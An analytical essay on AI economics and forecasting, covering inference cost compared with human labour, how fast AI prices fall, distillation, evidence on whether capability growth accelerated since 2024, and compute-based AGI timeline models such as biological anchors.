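In a later post, Redwood Research tested this on METR's public data. For each model, Redwood took the successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon, estimated their cost from the number of tokens, and divided it by the cost of paying a person to do the same tasks. The newest models completed such tasks for about 3% of human cost, and that ratio had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Redwood also recalculated the time horizons with a cap on spending per task. The horizons doubled about every three months with a cap of a quarter of human cost, with a cap of 1/32 of human cost, and with no cap.

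METR had a similar impression. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher said that METR's runs on longer tasks cost at least ten times less than a qualified person would. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using inference compute.

### Where the two disagree

Ord and Greenblatt both think that hourly costs rise steeply when a model works near its limit, but they differ over how to measure the cost of a task near the time horizon. Ord uses the budget per task at which a model's time horizon reaches a given length, while Redwood Research's analysis uses the actual cost of running the model on tasks of about that length.

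The two methods give very different cost estimates for GPT-5. The model completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its time horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. The estimates differ because METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths, so success on an eight-hour task raises the time horizon too. The model needs the large budget for those long tasks and leaves most of it unspent on the short ones. When Ord divides the full budget by the time horizon, he in effect assigns a 90-minute task the cost of a much longer one.

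Redwood Research's measure is better than Ord's for a company deciding whether to give a model a 90-minute task. Redwood estimates that Ord's method overstates the cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, it could also create or hide a trend across models.

The 3% figure understates the full cost because it leaves out failed attempts. On tasks at its 50% time horizon, a model fails on average once for every success. If failures also cost 3% of the human cost, each success costs 6%. If a failed attempt instead costs 30% before a spending cap stops it, each success costs 33%. Someone must also check which attempts succeeded. If each check takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, checking two attempts adds 20%. The total is then 53% of the human cost, so a company would save 47% rather than 97%.

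Ord's concern is better supported on tests whose questions stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and a practice version of AIME, which larger tasks can't explain. On GPQA Diamond, about half the measured progress among cost-efficient models was associated with higher spending. Spending mattered much less on the other two tests. Each trend in the record-holder's cost is based on only five to seven models.

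So higher spending relative to human cost probably explains little of the growth in METR's time horizons, but more of the progress on some tests of hard questions.

### How fast prices fall

All the models on Ord's chart were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to him that such a comparison can't show how quickly the same performance becomes cheaper afterwards. Epoch AI later tried to measure this by tracking the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, with the slowest fall in games (7- to 10-fold) and the fastest in mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

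In one example, an o3 model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
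| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) | Price per token, holding capability, speed and other features fixed | 3.3-fold | 3.8 years |
| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | Price per token at fixed capability, across the whole market | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

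The last two estimates measure price per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a task takes. They also average over many models, including ones that a buyer looking for the lowest price would ignore. Zhu also tried to calculate a price per completed task, but the data were too uncertain to show whether it had risen or fallen. This doesn't count against the 13-fold figure, because Zhu's series covers only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest option in Epoch AI's data.

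Costs also fall faster for newer capabilities. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Companies can charge a premium for a new model while few rivals match it, but competition then removes the premium.

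GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, fits this pattern. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that Sol matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of benchmarks at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of the saving comes from the price per token, which is a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. But an equal average doesn't guarantee equal results on every task. Sol scored three points lower than its own predecessor on the firm's coding index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

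The price of reaching a given benchmark score probably falls faster than the price of ordinary work. Epoch AI suspects that small, cheap models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and the price per question doesn't include the time people spend checking and fixing the results.

### Working out the lag

If a result first costs m times what users can afford, and the price falls r-fold each year, the wait in years is:

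t = ln m / ln r

If a result costs 100 times what is affordable and prices fall 13-fold a year, it will become affordable in 1.8 years (ln 100 / ln 13 = 4.61 / 2.56). If prices fall only threefold a year, it will take 4.2 years.

| First cost, as a multiple of the affordable cost | Prices fall 13-fold a year | 5-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 years | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
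| 100 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

Ord's most expensive case, o3 at $350 an hour, is about three times the human rate. Even if that figure is right, the cost of o3's level of performance would fall to the human rate within five months to a year. A company that would switch to AI only at a tenth of the human cost would wait between 1.3 and 3.1 years.

Assuming costs fall 13-fold every year is probably too slow for small gaps and too fast for very large ones. If the yearly fall slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stayed there, a 100-fold fall would take about 1.4 years instead of 1.8, but a 10,000-fold fall would take 4.2 years instead of 3.6.

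The dispute between Ord and Redwood Research matters most for whether the lag grows. If the cost of the best results triples each year relative to what users can afford, and the price of a given result falls 13-fold a year, the lag lengthens by about five months every year (ln 3 / ln 13 = 0.43). Affordable AI would then improve at 70% of the speed of the most capable AI. If prices fell only threefold a year, it would improve at half the speed. If Redwood Research is right that costs relative to human wages are not rising, the lag stays constant and affordable AI improves as fast as the most capable AI.

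### What makes inference cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues separated technical savings from competition by looking at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. On GPQA Diamond, their estimates imply that better methods cut prices 3.2-fold a year, cheaper chips 1.4-fold and competition 1.2-fold, for a combined 5.3-fold. On the AIME problems, the combined fall was 11.7-fold a year, including a factor of 2.5 from competition. Profit margins can shrink only so far, so the part due to competition can't last. Without competition, prices on both tests would have fallen a little under fivefold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold fall would take about three years.

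The chip figure may be too low for agents, whose speed depends heavily on memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth may come from buying more chips, which doesn't by itself lower costs. But the ratio implies that each unit of raw computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as it could a year earlier.

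Better methods let a smaller model match a larger one, or let a model reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail frontier models by a year or less on several measures. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

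Caching saves the most money in long sessions, where an agent rereads the same record before each action. The provider stores the results of processing that text instead of recomputing them. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 if they are cached. For an agent that makes 100 calls with 100,000 tokens of context each, input would cost $80 without caching and close to $4 if nearly all of the context were cached.

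### Amplify, then distil

A developer can also use expensive reasoning to produce training data. In the amplification step, the developer gives the model far more inference compute than users would pay for, through long reasoning or many attempts, and a checker keeps the correct answers. The developer then distils the results by training the same model, or a smaller one, to produce such answers with less compute.

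Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts. It needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. If training on the correct solutions raises its success rate to 50% on new problems of that kind, four attempts give it a 94% chance. The developer pays for the extra attempts once, and every later user benefits. If the solutions used for training cost $10 million to produce and the improved model saves $10 per task, the developer recovers the cost after a million tasks.

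The developer can then repeat the process. The improved model, given a large inference budget, may solve problems its predecessor couldn't solve at any affordable price, and those solutions become the next round's training data. If this keeps working, part of the spending on inference produces lasting improvements in the model, as well as paying for individual tasks.

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind introduced in 2017. It searched through possible continuations before each move and found better moves than its neural network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves found by the search, and the improved network made the next search stronger. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won.

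There is good evidence that a single round works for language models. Epoch AI describes training smaller models on a frontier model's reasoning as one of the main ways costs fall. It also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. But it finds heavily distilled models more brittle, and suspects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however good their teacher.

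Evidence on repeated rounds is mostly indirect and comes from reinforcement learning. In experiments by Cheng's team, reinforcement learning often let the model use its existing abilities with less compute, without adding new ones. On the planning task BoxNet, however, it did extend what the model could solve. To keep going, a loop would have to extend the model's abilities in every round.

Flaws in the checker would also do more damage as the problems got harder. Once correct answers are rare enough, even a checker that seldom accepts a wrong answer will accept more wrong answers than correct ones, and the model would then train on its own mistakes. Repeated rounds should therefore work best in formal mathematics and some kinds of programming, where software can reject nearly every wrong answer, and worst where a person has to judge the result.

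## Whether capability growth sped up, and whether that can last

Both main measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, have risen faster since late 2024 than they did when developers relied mainly on pre-training. This is what we would expect if reasoning training and larger inference budgets brought lasting gains. The timing and size of the change are less clear, as is whether the faster rate will continue.

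### The index since 2023

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models, using only models that set a record for their group on release. Scores for the 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose by about 6 points a year. Scores for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by about 14 points a year.

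The reasoning line was also higher on the day o1-mini came out, at 137.3 compared with about 132.6 for the other line, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. Reasoning models therefore brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. Forecasters should treat the jump and the slope separately, because the jump happened only once.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which ended in December 2025, didn't sort models by type. It fitted two connected lines to 17 record-holders and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for that date ends in August 2024, before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because connected lines can't represent a jump and bend too early when the data contain one. If we extend the two separate lines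 from the September analysis backwards, they cross in about February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

The September line predicted a score of 168 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Models fell behind it over the summer, and by mid-August the line had reached 164.5 while the highest score in the data was still Fable 5's 162.5 from June. The record then rose to 169 with GPT-6 Astra and to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2. A score of 174 is at the very top of the interval, which is unusual but not strong evidence by itself that the rate has risen again.

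### The time horizon

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026 and got the same long-run figure, 196 days. Growth was faster over shorter and more recent periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

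*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time for time horizons of about 3.6 months (110 days). Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons grow tenfold a year if they double every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months.

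Each successive estimate is shorter than the last, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a single break. Epoch AI did find a break in METR's older data at October 2024, after which the rate was about 40% faster. But the estimates come from different periods and sets of tasks, so they can't show the shape of the curve conclusively.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, reanalysed the results with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task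 look twice as long doubles every model's time horizon but does not change the growth rate.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical expert. Newer models' scores depend most on the hardest tasks, so capability growth would look slower than it was.

### Eight curves and four measures

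A broken line has more adjustable numbers than a straight one, so it nearly always fits past data better. Epoch AI's first analysis penalised the broken line for this and still favoured it by a factor of 5.7 on the stricter of two criteria. That is moderate evidence from 17 models, and Epoch AI had not compared the broken line with a smoothly accelerating curve.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test to compare eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. It fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Extra parameters don't automatically help a curve in this test, because a curve that fits random variation in old data predicts new data badly.

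Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. Because the study used the logarithm of the time horizon, a constant doubling time would have counted as steady progress, so acceleration means the doubling time got shorter. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several continuously steepening curves did nearly as well, but their forecasts differ because they keep steepening, while the line for reasoning models continues at a constant rate.

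The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the study could easily have missed a real acceleration.

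The three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning unusually well. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models perform poorly on such tasks, but not that they are improving slowly. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

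### Scales without a natural unit

Any claim of acceleration assumes that a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, the essay that compared the index to IQ, disputes this. If a benchmark score rises from 10% to 11%, then 13%, then 20%, the score is accelerating, but the underlying skill may have grown steadily.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with a convention. Its formula converts the difference between a model's ability and a question's difficulty into the odds of a correct answer. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds on a given question by the same factor, wherever the model starts, so going from a 10% to a 50% chance of answering correctly counts as much as going from 50% to 90%. This convention is reasonable, but nothing in the data requires it. We could stretch the lower part of the index and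 squeeze the upper part until the acceleration disappeared, without changing any model's rank.

The time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but each doubling may not require the same improvement in the model. If a model fails at each step with a small, independent probability, halving that probability doubles the length of task it completes half the time. A model with a 1% error rate per step manages 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate manages 693. A model that could repair all its mistakes would have an infinite time horizon, even if it were only slightly better than one that repaired most of them. Rapid growth in time horizons could therefore come from a modest improvement in error correction.

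Another problem is that researchers choose tests with current models in mind. They learn nothing from a test that every model passes or every model fails, so they add tasks that the latest models can partly do. These are often the tasks that developers are training for. Older models mostly score zero on them, so those models' place on the scale depends on a few older tests. METR reported in January 2026 that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and it has since added harder tasks.

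Results from ordinary work are much less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with those that companies measured on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and the work inside a company changes as its models improve. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour time horizon can do any 27-hour job.

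These objections don't rule out a real acceleration. The index and the time horizon use different scales, and both began rising faster at about the same time. But both are biased towards checkable tasks, so they can't show that capabilities accelerated in general.

### A one-time rise or a new rate

Matheus Popst, who writes about AI progress, shares Vladimir Nesov's view that capability got a one-off boost from RL catching up with pre-training. The same argument applies to longer reasoning, which also started from a low base. On this view, capability rises above its old trend, then grows at close to its old rate.

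Once RL has caught up, a tenfold increase in its compute will take about 17 months instead of four, if budgets grow fivefold a year. If the extra 8 points a year on the index came entirely from RL, and each tenfold increase added the same number of points, the extra would shrink to about 2 points a year. The index would then rise by about 8 points a year instead of 14.

A temporary speed-up would still leave a large permanent gain. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven, time horizons would be about nine times as long as on the old trend, a gain that would otherwise take nearly two more years at the old rate.

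Alternatively, the rate itself may have changed, perhaps because developers now have several ways to improve a model and can keep finding better training tasks and methods. Progress in 2026 is the best test so far, because RL compute had probably caught up, or nearly caught up, with pre-training compute by the end of 2025. The table starts from the best models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro (a score of 155) and Claude Opus 4.5 (a time horizon of about five hours), and extends each figure to November 2026.

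| | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Return to about the old rate | 161 to 163 | 16 hours |
| Fast rate continues | 168 | 50 hours |
| Observed | 174 | up to 27 hours |

The index is clear evidence that capability growth did not return to its old rate in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, and the November record exceeded even the fast prediction. The predicted slowdown might have seemed under way in August, after two months without a new record.

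The time horizon falls between the two predictions, but the comparison is poor because METR changed its tasks during the year. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was also very wide, from under 2 hours to 20 hours. If the model's true time horizon was 2.7 hours, 27 hours is about the tenfold growth that a 3.6-month doubling time implies in a year.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how noisy individual measurements are. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only ten weeks after Opus 4.5. That estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November the figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast.

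People who think the rise was a one-time event can reply that new one-time gains arrived in 2026. The pre-training loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster that year, and if gw is right, this came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can use only once. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the original prediction, because growth stays fast as long as one temporary gain follows another without a gap. Growth slows only when companies run out of new gains, and we can't predict from past trends when that will happen.

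### One doubling at each company

In November 2026, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company and attributed the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). In this analysis, Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025, a year after OpenAI's had reached its new level. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, with roughly linear progress before and after, so the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice.

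Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of whether capability growth sped up. The table uses only the first and last model in each period, and most of the recent scores have a 90% interval of about 3 points either way.

| Company | Period | Index | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (March 2023 to February 2025) | 126 to 138 | 6 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro (September 2024 to December 2025) | 137 to 155 | 15 |
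| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2025 to November 2026) | 155 to about 174 | about 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (July 2023 to September 2025) | 120 to 147 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (September 2025 to November 2026) | 147 to 174 | 24 |

Anthropic's rate doubled. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports nearly the same factor on Anthropic's internal version of the index. OpenAI's rate more than doubled and may have risen again in 2026, which doesn't fit a single doubling. But with errors of 3 points at each end, an increase from 15 to 20 could be due to chance.

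Comparing the companies over the same part of the scale avoids the problem of units, because any stretching affects both equally. OpenAI took 12 months to go from about 142 to 155, and Anthropic took just over 11. From 155 to 174, OpenAI took about 11 months and Anthropic took 9. The companies look more alike here than their slopes suggest, though Anthropic has recently been somewhat faster.

The dates matter because many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with its research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. nostalgebraist points out that nobody gave this explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. If large-scale RL caused the doubling at OpenAI, it could also have caused the later one at Anthropic, which adopted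 it after OpenAI.

Anthropic's pre-training losses give this some support. Among released models, they show no doubling to match the one in the index, so much of the extra improvement probably came after pre-training. The timing fits less well, because the index shows a gain from reasoning well before the late-2025 break. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model from four months earlier. nostalgebraist's explanation can be right only if Anthropic scaled up RL much further later that year, and the company hasn't published the compute figures that could confirm that.

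A larger model could also explain part of Anthropic's break. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal scores. The data fit quite well with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger class of model than Opus, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope. If the combination is right, part of the doubling was a one-time gain, and extrapolating the full slope would overstate future progress.

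If RL gives each company one lasting doubling in its rate of improvement, Anthropic's scores should keep rising by about 24 points a year through 2027, and OpenAI's possible second speed-up should turn out to be noise. If part of the gain came from Mythos's size, Anthropic's rate should drop towards 20 points a year. If the main cause is AI helping with research, both companies' rates should keep increasing as their models become more useful to researchers.

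## Forecasts built on training compute

Extending a capability trend is safe only while whatever drives it continues. An older method of forecasting starts from the inputs instead. The forecaster projects the growth of training compute, multiplies it by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and works out when the resulting effective compute will reach the amount some capability needs. If effective compute today is E, the threshold is T, compute grows c-fold a year and efficiency a-fold, the wait in years is:

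t = ln(T/E) / ln(c × a)

Chip orders and budgets are easier to project than benchmark scores. But nobody knows *T*, and estimates of *a* for language models range from 1.6 to 10.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was the most influential forecast of this kind. It tried to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra started from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP and used biology to make several guesses at the training compute AGI would need. One guess was the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. Others combined the computing power of a human brain with the length of the tasks an AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. A weighted average of these guesses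 gave a date in the 2050s.

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's report, and in a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but in Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold a year. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as fast as they had expected the two to grow together. Most of the error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI estimated had improved threefold a year. Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition and lowered it, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability.

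Astral Codex Ten describes the gap to AGI as about twelve factors of ten. The formula above gives 22 years to close that gap at growth of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in T moves the date by less than two years at either rate. The growth rate therefore mattered far more than the biological thresholds that critics mostly attacked in 2020.

With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion, but the match is only weak support because current opinion draws on the same trends. The threefold efficiency gain is also uncertain. In the simple calculation, a 1.6-fold gain would move the date from 2032 to 2036, and a tenfold gain would move it to 2028. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra for using single values for such quantities instead of ranges. Cotra's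 model gave a less than 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute would add about half an order of magnitude a year and better methods another half, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. He compared the projected growth with the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that AGI by 2027 was quite plausible.

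His projection of computing sites has held up well. For 2026, he expected a cluster equivalent to about a million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected four sites to reach about that size before the end of the year. His AGI forecast can't be tested yet because its date has not arrived.

Aschenbrenner also expected large gains from what he called unhobbling, which included reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tool use. He was right that these would matter, but he did not estimate their future contribution in orders of magnitude. That makes the forecast hard to score, because unhobbling could make up for any shortfall in effective compute.

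### Whether runs can keep growing to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training runs could physically keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030, but did not predict AGI.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
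| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit. Such a run would use about 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on chips drawing 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

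Fourfold annual growth from Llama 3.1 in mid-2024 implies a run of about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was well above the trend at the time but is now below it. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's run in January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be back on the trend. Training compute would then have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

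Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still found continued growth feasible and named investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. But growth can be feasible without being likely, and the Claude models of 2026 show that a company can reach the frontier with training runs far smaller than the physical limit.

### What a pause in scale would do

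If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Under the original Chinchilla fit, reducible loss then falls by 41% a year (30^−0.155 ≈ 0.59). If compute stops growing but efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, reducible loss falls by 24% a year (6^−0.155 ≈ 0.76). After three years, 21% of the original reducible loss would remain with growing compute, and 43% with flat compute.

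The effect of a pause depends mainly on the efficiency estimate, as the table shows for estimates from 1.6-fold to tenfold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Yearly fall in reducible loss, compute growing fivefold | Same, compute flat | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute, compute growing fivefold | Same, compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 28% | 7% | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | 34% | 16% | 2.6 | 6.3 |
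| 6-fold | 41% | 24% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 45% | 30% | 1.8 | 3.0 |

A pause roughly doubles the wait for a thousandfold increase under the sixfold estimate and more than quadruples it under the 1.6-fold figure. The sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores that longer reasoning helped raise, so it probably overstates how fast loss would fall in either case.

The table also assumes that a pause leaves the rate of improvement in methods unchanged. Whether that holds depends on what is paused, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Quadrupling R&D compute with the same labour makes progress 1.9 times as fast. A company that capped its largest training run but kept buying chips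 for experiments would slow down much less than one that froze both. Using this model, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research, compared with METR's 80%.

Forecasters disagree about how much to revise their timelines if pre-training stalls. The LessWrong post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that anyone who came to expect AGI sooner because of scaling laws should push their forecast later by a similar amount if scaling stops working. One reply was that pre-training only has to keep scaling until models with reinforcement learning can automate AI research. Nesov objected to treating GPT-4.5 as the test. He estimated that it used only about three times the compute of the models people were comparing it with, while the systems of 2028 to 2030 would allow 120 to 250 times as much as GPT-4.5.

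The symmetry argument is valid, but its premise looks weaker now than it did after GPT-4.5, because losses measured in 2026 show that pre-training did not stall permanently.

### Adding reinforcement learning and inference

A forecast of pre-training compute leaves out the compute used for inference and reinforcement learning (RL). A forecaster could include them by converting each into the increase in pre-training compute that would bring the same gain. Ord roughly equates a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute and, at the pessimistic end, with a millionfold increase in RL compute. At these rates, each order of magnitude of inference compute counts as two-thirds of an order of magnitude of pre-training compute, and each order of magnitude of RL compute counts as one-third.

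Suppose that in one year pre-training compute grows fivefold, while RL compute and inference compute per task each grow tenfold. Measured as equivalent growth in pre-training compute, these add 0.70, 0.33 and 0.67 orders of magnitude, for a total of 1.70, or about 50-fold. The next year, pre-training compute grows fivefold again, but RL compute has caught up with it and also grows only fivefold, and inference compute per task stays flat because users won't pay for longer reasoning. The total falls to 0.93 orders of magnitude, or about ninefold. A forecaster who tracked only pre-training would see fivefold growth in both years and miss both the extra growth in the first year and the slowdown in the second.

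Adding the terms together gives only an approximation. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with better pre-training gained more from RL, so the terms are not independent. The value of inference compute also varies greatly between tasks, as the AISI tests showed. A forecaster who adds a term for inference also has to lower the efficiency estimate to avoid counting the gains from longer reasoning twice.

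Most of the numbers needed to include inference properly in a forecast are secret. Companies don't publish pre-training and RL compute separately for each model, or how much compute their models use per task during training. Nobody has measured Ord's exchange rates on current models, and there is no good estimate of how fast RL methods are becoming more efficient. The forecast also needs a cost per task, to distinguish the first demonstration of a capability from its wide use.

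### How fast the supply is growing

The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute behind them. The table compares estimates from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold (4 to 6) |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
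| New AI computing capacity worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold |

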